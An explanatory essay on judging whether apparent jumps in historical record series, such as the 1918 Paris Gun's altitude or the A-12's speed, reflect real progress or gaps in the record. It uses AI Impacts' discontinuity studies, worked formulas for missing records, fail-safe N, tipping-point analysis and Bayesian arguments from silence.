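# Is a jump in a historical trend real? Judging gaps in the record and the military projects it may omit

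## What a jump in a historical record is, and how gaps can create or hide one

A jump in a historical record is an entry far beyond what the earlier entries would suggest. In 1918, for example, a German gun built to bombard Paris fired shells to a height of about 42 kilometres, well above every earlier entry in the list of altitude records. Either people had suddenly become able to send objects much higher, or the list is missing some earlier entries.

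A jump in any series pieced together from books, archives and official certificates may come from gaps in the record, whether the series tracks ship sizes, aircraft speeds or the output of cotton gins. Some achievements went unreported, some were secret, and often nobody has searched thoroughly. Judging whether a jump is real requires a measure of its size and some idea of which gaps could have produced it.

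### Measuring a jump

A record series gives the best known value up to each date, so it never falls. The prior rate is the average progress per year in that series over a stated period before the new record. The size of a jump, or discontinuity, is the number of years the new record's progress would have taken at the prior rate, minus the number of years it actually took.

These definitions follow AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the working method of a research group that studies the future of AI. Its own example runs as follows. The last record, five years ago, stood at 600 units, and the series had been gaining 2 units a year. Now a development reaches 800. The gain is 200 units, which at 2 units a year amounts to a hundred years of progress. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. In general:

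jump = (new record − old record) / prior rate − years between them

Because the formula ends by subtracting the time since the last record, it gives zero if nobody improves on a record for a century and then someone makes a century's worth of progress at once. Progress has to be ahead of schedule, not just sudden, to count as a jump in this sense.

Estimating the prior rate takes most of the judgement. AI Impacts uses the average progress between the first and last points of some stretch of the series, rather than fitting a line through all the points. A researcher chooses where the stretch begins. If a series was flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards, the researcher may measure the rate for a 1992 entry from 1967 only. The researcher also chooses the shape of the trend, nearly always linear or exponential. In the example, assuming exponential growth of a third of a percent a year (2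 units on 600) would reduce the jump from 95 years to about 81, which hardly matters.

The choice of trend curve can greatly change the size of a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the steamship *Great Eastern* around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. Against a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than any exponential, the same ship is only 11 or 13 years ahead. Missing ships do not account for this difference.

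### What the AI Impacts project did

AI Impacts collected these cases to help judge whether progress in artificial intelligence is likely to jump. Its researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. For each suggestion, they looked for a metric with usable historical data, so their choice of metric depended partly on what data they could find. They dropped many suggestions because they found no such data.

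That left 38 trends in about 21 areas. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it covers more than ten years of progress and large if it covers more than a hundred. The trends contained 88 such jumps, 39 of them large. The project calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged it to be a clear departure from a well-formed trend. Only 20 of the 88 jumps were robust, including 14 of the large ones.

The robustness judgement gives some protection against gaps, because a new point that misses the line through the earlier ones shouldn't be very surprising when those points are few or scattered. AI Impacts also declines to test some points at all, for instance when there are fewer than two earlier points or when the researchers expect that earlier data are missing. This is sensible, but it means that a real jump in a badly documented period will never appear in the results. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends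 in altitude* (2018), the search for jumps begins only in 1783, with the first run of balloon records, because earlier figures are hard or impossible to find.

The project doesn't give a base rate for jumps, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. They found at least one large, robust jump in 32% of the trends, which AI Impacts acknowledges is at most a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Even that bound could be too low, since the researchers examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Without a reliable general rate, judging the case of the 1918 gun requires looking at the gaps in that particular series.

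### How a gap misleads

Most obviously, a run of small steps can look like a jump if nobody wrote them down. This may well have happened in the early history of the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed. *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* (AI Impacts, 2020) measures pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. The foot gin, which enters the data in 1747, and Joseph Eve's mill gin of 1788 each look like a jump of more than a thousand years. But most of the figures are second-hand or third-hand claims about unspecific observations in the 1700s. AI Impacts thinks it is very likely missing a lot from this period, and can't tell whether the two jumps are real or come from gaps in the data.

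Finding a missing step divides a jump but doesn't necessarily remove it. If a lost record of 700 units fell halfway through the five years in the earlier example, and the rate stayed at 2 units a year, the 95-year jump would become two jumps of 47.5 years each, both still moderate.

Cautious rules for compiling a dataset can have a similar effect on a small scale. When AI Impacts knows only that some progress happened between 2010 and 2015, it enters all of it at 2015, and when a source gives a value of 10 to 12, it enters 10. These rules reasonably limit the series to what the researchers are confident of, but late dating bunches progress together, and a low figure for the old record makes the next advance look bigger. The researchers say they may note the higher value where it would affect the following point.

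A gap can also hide an earlier peak, so that the jump gets the wrong date. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 is a mild example. The plausible figures that AI Impacts found all seem to belong to improved versions, the earliest from two years later, so the dataset records a 23-year jump for an improved gin. The original must have performed somewhat worse, and it was at most a 25-year jump. If it accounted for half of the progress since Eve's gin, it was a 13-year jump, and the improved version no longer reaches the ten-year threshold.

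Deliberate secrecy produces the same kind of gap. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* includes only official records, meaning those ratified by the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, which sets the rules for aviation records. In February 1964 the official record was a Soviet one of 1,665 mph. That month the White House announced that an American aircraft had "repeatedly broken" it in secret. The aircraft belonged to the family of the A-12, a reconnaissance plane that Lockheed built for the CIA. According to *Archangel*, the CIA's history of the programme, an A-12 first flew briefly at Mach 3, or roughly 2,000 mph, in July 1963. The official series doesn't show a speed like this until 1 May 1965, at least 21 months later, when the YF-12A, the Air Force's interceptor version, set a record of 2,070.1 mph.

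CIA leaders opposed using an A-12 for the record attempt partly because an international organisation without security clearance would have had to oversee it. A list that includes only certified achievements will therefore omit secret ones, however carefully someone compiles it. CIA reports that an A-12 reached more than 2,200 mph in the same month as the official record. CIA's *About the A-12 OXCART* states that the plane still holds the speed record for piloted air-breathing jets. If so, a complete record series would exclude every official record such jets have set since then.

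This did very little harm. The official step from 1,665 to 2,070 mph is about three years of progress at the 129 mph a year that AI Impacts calculates for 1956 to 1965, well short of the ten-year threshold. The secret flights change the date of a modest advance, but they do not change AI Impacts' verdict on the series.

A missed event had a larger effect on the record for the longest single lightning flash, which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) certifies. WMO (2020) recognised a 709 km flash over Brazil in October 2018, more than double the previous record of 321 km from 2007. A 768 km flash in April 2020 later replaced it. WMO (2025) then announced an 829 km flash from October 2017, which the original analysis of the storm had missed and a re-examination found. Because this flash was earlier and longer than those of 2018 and 2020, neither of them was a record, and the series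 jumps directly from 321 to 829 km. The incomplete list had dated the jump a year late and made it 120 km too small.

Gaps further back can change the size of a jump even when the new record and the one just before it stay the same, because they can make the prior rate too high or too low. Suppose that the rate of 2 units a year in the original example comes from a first known value of 500 units, fifty years before the record of 600. If the true record at that earlier date turns out to have been 590, the series gained only 10 units in fifty years, so the prior rate falls to 0.2 units a year and the jump to 800 grows from 95 years to 995. Suppose instead that an older source shows a record of only 100 units a hundred years before the 600. If the researcher measures the rate from there, it rises to 5 units a year and the jump shrinks to 35 years.

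The choice of past rate also matters in real data. In the cotton gin data, the rate of progress appears to rise from about 0.05% a year to about 4% a year around 1747, an eightyfold increase, though AI Impacts warns that the data are too sparse for firm conclusions. Whitney's gin appears to represent decades of progress at the faster rate, but it would represent millennia at the slower one.

Some jumps are so big that they would remain large despite this sort of error. A balloon that reached 4,000 metres in 1784 counts as a jump of 1,032 years at the previous rate of progress, but that rate is based on very rough guesses about kites and an exploding gunpowder store. AI Impacts notes that the jump would remain large even if the true rate were ten times higher or lower. By the formula, a rate ten times higher would reduce the jump to just over a hundred years, which would only narrowly count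 as large.

AI Impacts also says that completeness matters more for measuring jumps than for estimating a trend. It calculates the prior rate as the average between the first and last points of a stretch, so missing entries in the middle don't affect it. But a missing entry just before the new record changes the measured size of the jump.

### Record highs and counts

Everything so far concerns record highs, but many historical series are counts, such as the number of storms or battles in each decade. Gaps affect counts differently because every missing event, large or small, lowers the total. If ten events happen each year, and the surviving sources captured three of them in 1850 and nine in 1950, the count triples only because recording improved.

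A count by the AI Impacts project has this weakness. Across all the years of all its metrics, the project found jumps at a rate of around 0.02% per year, and it warns that this figure depends heavily on how often one includes thousands of early years with poor data. Those years greatly increase the denominator but can add hardly any jumps, because finding a jump requires enough data to calculate one.

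Better recording raises a series of record highs only when it reveals something above the existing record. Detecting twice as many short lightning flashes would raise the flash count but not the record length. The record jumped from 321 to 709 km because the new instruments could measure longer flashes. The earlier record came from ground networks, which WMO explains can observe flashes only up to a certain size. The later flashes were recorded by satellites, which watch a far larger area. The certified lengths don't suggest that lightning itself had changed. For a series of highs, whether the old methods had an upper limit therefore matters more than how many events they missed overall.

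Many gaps are harmless because a record series keeps only the best value so far. Finding a missing entry changes the series only if that entry beat the record at its own date. For example, a lost cannon shot from 1850 that didn't rise as high as earlier balloons has no effect on the altitude record. A gap between two records with similar values can't hide much progress either. If the record was 600 units in 1900 and 604 in 1930, all the lost advances in between add up to at most 4 units, or two years of progress at 2 units a year. This is why AI Impacts searched most carefully just before an apparent jump, and cared less about periods between known records with little total progress.

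Whether a missing entry matters depends on the series being studied. The lost cannon shot might have been the highest that any gun had fired, in which case it would belong in a record series for guns. AI Impacts was inconsistent in collecting altitudes that were not overall records, and it cautions in its altitude study that they give an incomplete picture of progress within each type of object. Judging whether the 1918 gun was a leap for artillery, and not just for altitude, would require the gun altitudes that were not overall records.

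## Calculating how much missing data would erase a jump

Before searching archives for missing entries, a researcher can calculate which ones would change the verdict on a jump. Some would be too low to change it even if they beat the record of their day. The calculation takes a few minutes and gives the researcher a specific question, such as whether anyone could have reached 400 units by 1905, which is much easier to investigate than whether anything is missing.

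### Adding one missing record

In symbols, the size of a jump is:

D = (V2 − V1)/r − (t2 − t1)

Here V1 and t1 are the value and date of the old record, V2 and t2 are those of the new one, and r is the prior rate.

An invented series has records of 100 units in 1850, 200 in 1900 and 600 in 1910. It gained 100 units in the fifty years to 1900, so r is 2 units a year. The next 400 units would have taken 200 years at that rate but took ten, so D is 190 years.

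Now suppose that someone reached 400 units in 1905 but the dataset omits that record. Adding it reduces the 1910 record's margin over the previous record from 400 units to 200. At 2 units a year, the 1910 jump becomes 200/2 − 5, or 95 years.

Including the missing record also raises the prior rate. The series gained 300 units from 1850 to 1905, or about 5.5 units a year. At this rate the last 200 units would take about 37 years. They took five, from 1905 to 1910, so the 1910 jump falls to about 32 years.

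The record of 400 is itself a jump of 95 years, because the prior rate was still 2 units a year when it was set. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the discovery had removed most of the original jump. The researcher has to check the missing record's jump as well as the original one.

A missing record can even make a jump bigger. If someone reached 201 units in 1909, the series had barely risen in nine years before the 1910 record added 399 units. At the fixed rate, the jump is 198.5 years, slightly more than before. Re-estimating the rate from 1850 lowers it to about 1.7 units a year and increases the jump to about 232 years. A missing record raises the prior rate only if it lies above the old trend line, which stood at 218 units in 1909.

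### Solving for the value that matters

The same formula gives the value that a missing record would need. Call the missing record's value V* and its date t*, and let T be the largest jump that the researcher is willing to ignore. With the rate fixed, the later jump is no more than T if:

V* ≥ V2 − r(T + t2 − t*)

The missing record's own jump is no more than T if:

V* ≤ V1 + r(T + t* − t1)

In the invented series, a missing record from 1905 must have a value between 390 and 410 to meet both conditions under AI Impacts' threshold of a hundred years for a large jump. A record of 300 would leave a large jump in 1910, and a record of 500 would create one in 1905. The date has little effect on this range, which is 382 to 402 for a record from 1901.

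For the ten-year threshold, the first condition requires at least 570 units in 1905 and the second allows no more than 230, so no single record can meet both. In general, one missing record can bring both jumps down to T only if the original jump was no more than twice T.

If the researcher re-estimates the rate after adding the missing record, the first condition changes. Let V0 and t0 be the value and date at which the trend begins, here 100 units in 1850. The later jump is then no more than T if:

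V* ≥ (aV2 + bV0)/(a + b), where a = t* − t0 and b = T + t2 − t*

For 1905, this lowers the minimum from 390 to about 272 units for the hundred-year threshold, and from 570 to about 493 for the ten-year threshold. The maximum, above which the missing record would itself be a large jump, stays at 410 because nothing before 1905 has changed. Any missing record between 272 and 410 would therefore leave the series without a large jump. A record of about 330 would make the largest remaining jump as small as possible, leaving two jumps of about 60 years each.

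The formulas also work for exponential trends if the researcher replaces each value with its logarithm and expresses r as a growth rate. The choice between a linear and an exponential trend deserves as much attention as any missing record. AI Impacts tends to treat a series as exponential when its shape is ambiguous, as it is with only three points, and as linear when it doesn't curve upwards. If the invented series doubled every fifty years before 1900, tripling from 200 to 600 represents about 79 years of progress, and the jump is 69 years instead of the 190 calculated with a linear trend. The missing record of 400 then splits it into jumps of 45 and 24 years.

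### Fixed and re-estimated rates

At a fixed rate, the two smaller jumps always add up to the original one, because the missing record divides both the distance from V1 to V2 and the time between them into two parts. In the example, 190 years became 95 and 95. Any number of missing records would likewise redistribute the excess progress without changing the total.

Bringing every jump down to ten years would take at least 18 missing records, because the 190 years must be spread over at least 19 jumps. Eighteen would be enough only if they rose in nearly equal steps, each about 21 units higher than the last and about half a year later. One well-placed record is enough to bring every jump under a hundred years.

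If the rate can change, far fewer missing records may be enough to erase the jump. Each one makes fast progress look more normal, so the next step stands out less. The table shows the size of this effect for the invented series.

| How the researcher sets the rate | Jumps left by a missing 400 in 1905 | Missing records needed to bring every jump down to ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 units a year | 95 and 95 years | 18 |
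| Averaged from 1850 each time | 95 and 32 years | 8, if evenly spaced in time |
| Averaged from 1900 as soon as progress speeds up | 95 and 0 years | 1 |

The single record in the last row would be 222 units in 1901. It counts as a jump of exactly ten years, which doesn't exceed the threshold. If the researcher decides that a new trend of 22 units a year began in 1900, the rise to 600 in 1910 is only about eight years ahead of that trend. This one small advance erases a jump of 190 years, but almost entirely because the researcher chose to start a new trend.

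AI Impacts has a rule that prevents this. Its researchers reassess the trend at each data point, but they don't expect much faster progress after only one jump. They start a new trend at the third point, after two jumps in a row. With the missing record of 400 included, the invented series has two jumps in a row, in 1905 and 1910. If the next record were 800 units in 1915, a researcher following the rule would compare it with the rate of 40 units a year since 1900 and find no jump. It would be another jump of 95 years if compared with the original rate of 2 units a year.

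After a first jump, it is often unclear what trend to expect. Grace (2020) gives the example of the Egyptian pyramids in *Discontinuous progress in history*, a summary of the AI Impacts findings. The tallest human structures took seven thousand years to go from five metres to thirteen. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century a run of five record pyramids had reached 146.5 metres. The second of them, at Meidum, is also a large jump by the project's calculation, but Grace doesn't count it as robust because the first jump left the future trend so uncertain. The pyramid builders' pace also turned out to be a poor guide to later heights, since nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

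The hyperbolic curve that shrank the *Great Eastern*'s jump can remove others entirely. AI Impacts found eight jumps in one series for the size of British Royal Navy ships and eleven in another, but Grace notes that neither series would have any if measured against a hyperbolic trend. A researcher who finds that a few missing records would erase a jump should repeat the calculation at the fixed rate, to see how much of the change comes from the records rather than from the choice of curve.

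### The averaging argument

Even when nobody has searched a gap properly and any number of records may be missing from it, it is possible to show that progress must have been unusually fast at some point.

AI Impacts makes this argument about balloon altitude records. Its series goes from 4,000 metres in 1784 to 7,280 metres in 1803, a jump equal to 1,693 years of progress, but the researchers did not search thoroughly for records in between. They point out that even if balloonists had improved steadily over those twenty or so years, they would have made about 85 extra years of progress each year, so they must have made at least that much in at least one year.

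The general result follows from dividing the gap into n years. Each year's excess progress is that year's gain divided by r, minus one year. The gains add up to V2 − V1 and the years add up to n, so the yearly excesses add up to D. If every excess were less than D/n, the total would be less than D, so at least one year must have an excess of D/n or more. In the invented series, D/n is 190/10 = 19, so some year between 1900 and 1910 had at least 19 years of extra progress.

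This is consistent with the earlier result that 18 missing records could bring every jump down to ten years, because those records would be only about six months apart and a single year would contain about two of the jumps. Adding enough small steps can make each jump as small as one likes, but there is a limit to how far it can reduce the progress made in the fastest year.

The averaging argument is therefore about how fast a field moved, and it can't show that any single invention was responsible. The progress could have come from twenty workshops making small improvements in the same year. AI Impacts separates these two questions in its altitude study because a rising object passes through every height on the way up, so altitude never jumps if it is measured finely enough. To find jumps, the researchers had to measure progress either over short periods or from single innovations. They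 chose short periods, which suits the averaging argument.

The argument guarantees a year with more than T years of excess progress only if the gap is shorter than D/T years. For the 1803 balloon, the gap was 19 years. That is well below the limit of about 169 years for T = 10, so at least one year must have had more than ten years of excess progress. It is slightly above the limit of about 17 years for T = 100, so a year with more than a hundred is not certain, and AI Impacts says only that a large jump was very likely. That seems fair, since progress would have to be remarkably even for no year to rise slightly above the average.

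The argument depends on a fixed rate. AI Impacts also applies it to the Paris Gun of 1918, and admits in a note that it ignores how expectations would change after two jumps in a row. Suppose four records are missing from the invented series: 280 units in 1902, 360 in 1904, 440 in 1906 and 520 in 1908. At the fixed rate, adding them splits the original jump into five jumps of 38 years each. Under AI Impacts' rule for new trends, the first jump is still 38 years, but the second is about 21 years at the rate averaged from 1850. After that the researcher expects 40 units a year, which matches the series, so the last three jumps disappear and only 59 of the 190 years remain. The series still speeds up around 1900, but it no longer contains a large jump.

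The calculation also depends on reliable values at both ends of the gap. If the true record in 1900 was 500 units instead of 200, the jump to 600 shrinks to 40 years even at the old rate of 2 units a year, and the guarantee falls from 19 years to 4. An exaggerated figure for the new record would likewise overstate the jump. Searching within the gap can't correct either error, so the last known record before the jump needs checking separately.

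Wrong dates can be as harmful as missing data. This is a realistic problem because AI Impacts dates uncertain advances late. Suppose someone reached the 200 units by 1880, but the dataset gives 1900. Correcting the date raises the prior rate to 3.3 units a year, reduces the jump to 90 years, and lengthens the gap to 30 years. The averaging argument then guarantees only three extra years of progress in the fastest year.

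### Fail-safe N

Researchers in medicine and psychology face a similar problem when they combine many studies in a meta-analysis. Journals prefer to publish positive results, so the published studies may be a biased sample. Rosenthal described the extreme case in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (1979), where the journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance and the other 95% sit in file drawers. He proposed calculating how many unpublished studies would overturn a result.

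The number later became known as the fail-safe N. Each study has a Z score, which measures how many standard errors its result lies from zero. For k published studies, and the usual one-sided 5% significance level, the formula is:

N = (sum of the Z scores)²/2.706 − k

The constant is the square of 1.645, the Z score at that significance level. *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos, 2014) also gives Rosenthal's rule of thumb, under which publication bias is a minimal concern if N is more than 5k + 10. For example, ten studies with a Z score of 2 each have a fail-safe N of about 138, above the threshold of 60.

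The calculation assumes that the hidden studies average exactly zero. If they averaged −2 in this example, seven of them would make the combined result insignificant. The statistician Janet Elashoff raised this objection in 1978 to an early use of the idea, which claimed that 65,000 hidden studies would be needed to cancel out a review of 345 studies. She wrote that no more than 345 would be needed if the hidden studies could be negative (quoted in Heene, 2010, *A brief history of the Fail Safe Number in Applied Research*).

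The method can fail even when the hidden studies are only slightly negative on average. In *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, Scargle (1999) imagines a thousand studies of an effect that doesn't exist. Journals publish the 50 with the highest Z scores and reject the other 950, whose scores average about −0.11. The published studies look overwhelmingly significant, and the fail-safe formula implies that explaining them away would take about 78 hidden studies for every published one, when in fact 19 for every published one explain them completely.

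Cochrane, an organisation that produces reviews of medical evidence, advises its authors against the method. Its handbook notes that the answer depends heavily on the effect assumed for the unpublished studies, and that the method focuses on whether a result is statistically significant instead of on the size of the effect. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) accepts that the method neither detects nor corrects publication bias, but still describes it as a quick check on how robust an estimate is, which is about all the number can be used for.

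The figure of 18 missing records has the same weakness. It assumes a fixed rate, and it fell to eight or even one when that assumption changed. There is also no general rule for how many missing records are too many to be plausible. A better approach is to compare the number with separate evidence about how much is missing. *Driving factors of auditory category learning success* (2025), a meta-analysis that still uses fail-safe N for its brain-imaging results, partly does this. It sets its lower threshold at 30% of the number of included studies, based on an earlier estimate that about 30 null studies go unpublished for every 100 in the literature.

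Counting missing results is also less useful for record series than for meta-analyses, because the value and date of a missing record matter more than how many are missing. In a meta-analysis, every null study lowers the average a little, so enough of them will overturn any result. The equivalent in a record series is an achievement that failed to beat the record, and a thousand of those would change nothing. But one missing record of 400 units would halve the largest jump in the invented series.

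### Tipping-point analysis

A closer parallel comes from clinical trials, where some patients drop out before the end. Researchers usually estimate the missing results by assuming that these patients fared much like similar patients who stayed. In a tipping-point analysis, they then make the estimates steadily worse until the trial's conclusion changes. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes plans to do this in two trials, evoke and evoke+. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* explains that when there is a formula for the result, researchers can set the result to zero and solve for the missing quantity directly. Solving for V* works the same way, with T in place of zero.

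The tipping point then has to be compared with how large a difference is plausible. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* gives a simulated example in which patients report their own health after treatment. The estimated benefit vanishes if the treated patients who didn't report were 7.2 points worse off than predicted, and it loses statistical significance at about 4.7 points. Known differences between patients who did and didn't report were equivalent to 4 to 6 points. A further hidden difference of 7.2 points would be at the edge of what is plausible, so the missing data are unlikely to erase the benefit but could plausibly remove its statistical significance.

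In a study of spinal cord stimulation, fewer than half of the patients attended every visit. *The Influence of Missing Data on Disabilities in Patients* found that the conclusion would change only if the missing disability scores were about 17 or 18 points worse than estimated. A doctor can judge whether a difference that large is believable without knowing the missing scores.

The simplest form of tipping-point analysis used in clinical trials doesn't work for jumps. As *On clinical trial fragility due to patients lost to follow up* explains, it gives the missing patients the most extreme possible outcomes and checks whether the result survives. But an extreme missing record can create an earlier jump of its own. If someone reached 599 units in 1901, the 1910 record would no longer be a jump, but the 1901 record would be a jump of 198.5 years. An intermediate value would reduce the largest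 jump far more, so the calculation has to give a range and not just a minimum.

Unlike a trial's organisers, who know how many patients dropped out, a historian usually doesn't know whether any records are missing. The historian therefore has to judge the range for V* against what people at the time could have built and what others would have noticed. For the invented series, the question is whether anyone could have reached between 390 and 410 units in 1905, or between 272 and 410 if the rate is re-estimated. A missing record of 400 is easy to believe if several known machines from that year reached 380. If the best known machine reached only 210, someone would have had to nearly double its performance without the achievement being recorded.

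## Judging whether a missing record would have left a trace

If someone had nearly doubled the performance of the best known machine in 1905, other people would probably have written about it. If a search finds no such report, that is a reason to think the improvement never happened. Historians call this kind of reasoning an argument from silence.

Such arguments can be sound or badly wrong, and Cook (2011) gives an example of each. People believe the dodo is extinct because nobody has seen one in three centuries. Scientists believed that the coelacanth, a fish they knew only from fossils, had died out 65 million years ago, until a fisherman caught one in 1938. People would almost certainly have seen any surviving dodos, because they were large flightless birds that lived on a single island, but a fish in deep water could easily escape attention.

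### The odds formula

The strength of a silence depends on the detection probability, d. This is the chance that an event, had it happened, would appear in the sources searched and be found there. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a fruitless search should change the researcher's mind. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a missing record existed divided by the probability that it didn't:

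new odds = old odds × (1 − d)

The factor 1 − d is the chance of finding nothing even though the record existed. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that someone reached about 400 units in 1905. The odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If d is 0.9, an empty search reduces the odds to about 0.043, which is a probability of about 4%. If d is 0.5, the probability falls only to about 18%.

| Probability before the search | After, if d = 0.2 | After, if d = 0.5 | After, if d = 0.9 | After, if d = 0.99 |
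|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 13% | 1.5% |

The formula assumes that false reports are negligible. Strictly, the researcher should divide 1 − d by the chance of finding nothing if the record never existed, which is slightly less than one because people make mistakes and exaggerate. This correction rarely matters, since even a one in ten chance of finding a false report would only raise the 4% in the example to 4.5%. False reports matter far more when a search does find something.

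The value of d depends on what the missing record would have been. A machine that reached 400 units when its best known rival reached 210 would have attracted much more attention than one that reached 211.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that failing to find evidence of something is itself evidence that it doesn't exist, under three fairly weak conditions. The searcher must be uncertain whether the thing exists, the evidence sought must be more likely if it exists than if it doesn't, and the searcher must take account of everything else they know. Under these conditions, the saying that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence" is false. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used it in 2002 when discussing weapons inspectors who had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

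He illustrates other relevant knowledge with bear tracks. Untouched snow around a cabin normally suggests that no bear has visited. But if a friend who always covers up bear tracks is staying there, untouched snow isn't evidence either way. In the formula, the friend reduces d to zero, as a perfectly effective military censor would. Failing to look has the same effect, because someone who never checks the snow sees no tracks whether or not a bear came. A record's absence from a dataset is therefore no evidence against its existence if the compilers never searched the sources where it would have appeared.

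Stephens notes that his argument shows which way belief should move but not how far. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, likewise conclude that the textbook examples of this reasoning are weak rather than unsound. The table shows how weak this reasoning can be, since an empty search hardly changes belief when d is 0.2.

### Silence about one step and about many

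The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the saying in 2009, partly as it applies to gaps in the fossil record. According to Nunley's *Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober’s Defense of Common Ancestry*, Sober holds that finding an intermediate form supports common ancestry far more strongly than a persistent gap counts against it.

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers would have a 1% chance of finding a fossil of an intermediate species if it had existed (d = 0.01), and a 0.01% chance of finding a misleading fossil if it hadn't. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that the species existed by about 0.99, and finding a fossil multiplies them by 100. Similarly, one genuine test report from a poorly preserved archive can outweigh years of fruitless searching. The imbalance shrinks as d rises, and at a d of 0.99 an empty search would reduce the odds a hundredfold.

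Nunley, who accepts common ancestry, objects that Sober does not address the most serious challenge from the fossil record, especially for theories of gradual change. Gradual change implies a long series of intermediates. Finding none of them can be strong evidence against gradual change, even if the absence of any single one is weak evidence.

The invented series needed 18 missing records to bring every jump down to ten years at a fixed rate. If a search had a 20% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it would miss all 18 only about 2% of the time, but it would miss a single record 80% of the time. An empty search is therefore much stronger evidence against many small missing steps than against a single large one, unless something hid all the small steps together. If they all took place in one secret workshop, for example, the chance of missing all 18 could be close to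 80%.

### From the event to the researcher

In *The Argument from Silence* (2014), the philosopher Timothy McGrew suggested a way to estimate d. Milstead sets out McGrew's three questions in *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018). The questions are how likely an author was to notice the event, how likely he was to record it if he noticed it, and how likely the record, if he made one, was to survive and become known to present-day historians. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an approximate d for that author.

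If each answer is 0.9, d is about 0.73, and a 50% belief that the event never happened should rise to 79%. If each answer is 0.67, d is only 0.3, and the same belief should rise to less than 60%.

For technical records, it helps to split McGrew's last question into four: whether the document survived, whether its owner released it, whether anyone indexed it, and whether the researcher found it. Even if each of the resulting six steps is 90% likely, d is only 0.53, and a 30% probability that the missing record existed falls only to 17%. Lowering it to 5% would take a d of about 0.88, or about 98% for each step. A single document trail is rarely that reliable, so finding nothing is usually convincing only after checking several trails.

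**Noticing.** The researcher should ask who could have observed the event. Herodotus and Thucydides, Greek historians of the fifth century BC, never mention Rome. Josephus, writing in the first century AD, explained that the Greeks had learned of the Romans late and with difficulty. For a series of record achievements, someone also had to measure each one. A gun crew can fire a shell without working out how high it rose. One way to estimate the chance that someone took the measurement is to count how often people measured the relevant quantity for comparable achievements from the period.

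Authors leave out things they certainly knew. *8 Examples of the Weaknesses of the Argument from Silence* (2022), a post on a Christian apologetics blog, notes that Ulysses S. Grant's memoirs don't mention the Emancipation Proclamation. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (2023), Madsen and Yousefi suggest that a source's silence often reflects conflicting motives. A showman who sold tickets to balloon ascents had good reason to announce a record, while an arms ministry might have had good reason to hide one.

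The best guide to whether an author would have recorded an event is how regularly that author reported similar events. The historian Knut Helle uses similar reasoning for the Norwegian town of Bergen in *Medieval fires in Bergen* (1998). The saga of King Sverre has information about Bergen for twenty of the twenty-five years of his reign, and Helle thinks its writers are unlikely to have missed a major fire.

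**Survival.** Old registers, numbered volumes and citations can show how many documents once existed. If a ministry's register lists 200 test reports and 120 remain, about 60% have survived. Information from the lost documents may also survive in other texts. Only two short fragments remain of the saga of the later King Magnus Håkonsson, but Helle explains that Icelandic annalists had already taken many entries from it, including one about a fire in Bergen's royal hall in 1266.

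The archive's rules and lists of closed files may show what share of the relevant material has been released. Secrecy can keep a whole class of files closed for decades, and in that case failing to find such a file in the reading room is very weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

**Indexing.** A catalogue may describe a box of papers without listing what is in it, or use terms the researcher doesn't think of. Gunners, for example, call the highest point of a shell's path its maximum ordinate, so a search for "altitude" could miss their records. The researcher can pick some relevant documents directly from the boxes, then check how many a catalogue search would have found.

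**Finding.** People can overlook evidence they already have, as they did with the 829 km lightning flash. The known-item test described below is the most direct way to estimate how often this happens.

The chain is longer if the researcher relies on second-hand sources. Milstead's main example is an argument by the nineteenth-century critic Walter Cassels about Papias, an early Christian bishop whose writings are lost. The church historian Eusebius doesn't say that Papias mentioned the Gospels of Luke and John, so Cassels concluded that Papias didn't know them. His argument requires that, if Papias had known them, all three of McGrew's steps would have succeeded for Papias and then again for Eusebius. If each of the six steps is 95% likely to succeed, Eusebius's silence should raise a 50% belief in Cassels's conclusion to 79%. If each is 60% likely, the belief should rise only to about 51%.

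Modern reference books create a similar problem. An encyclopaedia of aviation will lack a flight from 1905 if no journalist reported it, but also if the encyclopaedia's editors never saw the report or thought the flight too minor. Searching the newspapers of 1905 directly avoids the gaps the editors introduced.

### Steps and sources that fail together

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose that an archive held both a test report and the only index to it, and had a 50% chance of burning down. The report and the index each had a 50% chance of surviving, and multiplying these gives 25%. But the index survived whenever the report did, so the chance that both survived is 50%. Treating the two losses as independent makes d too low and makes the silence look like weaker evidence than it is.

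Treating several sources as independent when they aren't usually makes their silence look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose three newspapers each had a 60% chance of reporting a record if there was one. If they were independent, all three would have missed it only 6.4% of the time, and finding nothing in any of them would reduce a 30% probability that the record existed to under 3%. Now suppose there was a 30% chance that a censor would suppress the story everywhere. Each newspaper can still have a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all three are silent rises to about 30%, and the 30% probability falls only to about 11%. Checking a hundred more newspapers under the same censor would barely reduce it further, but checking a foreign newspaper outside the censor's control might.

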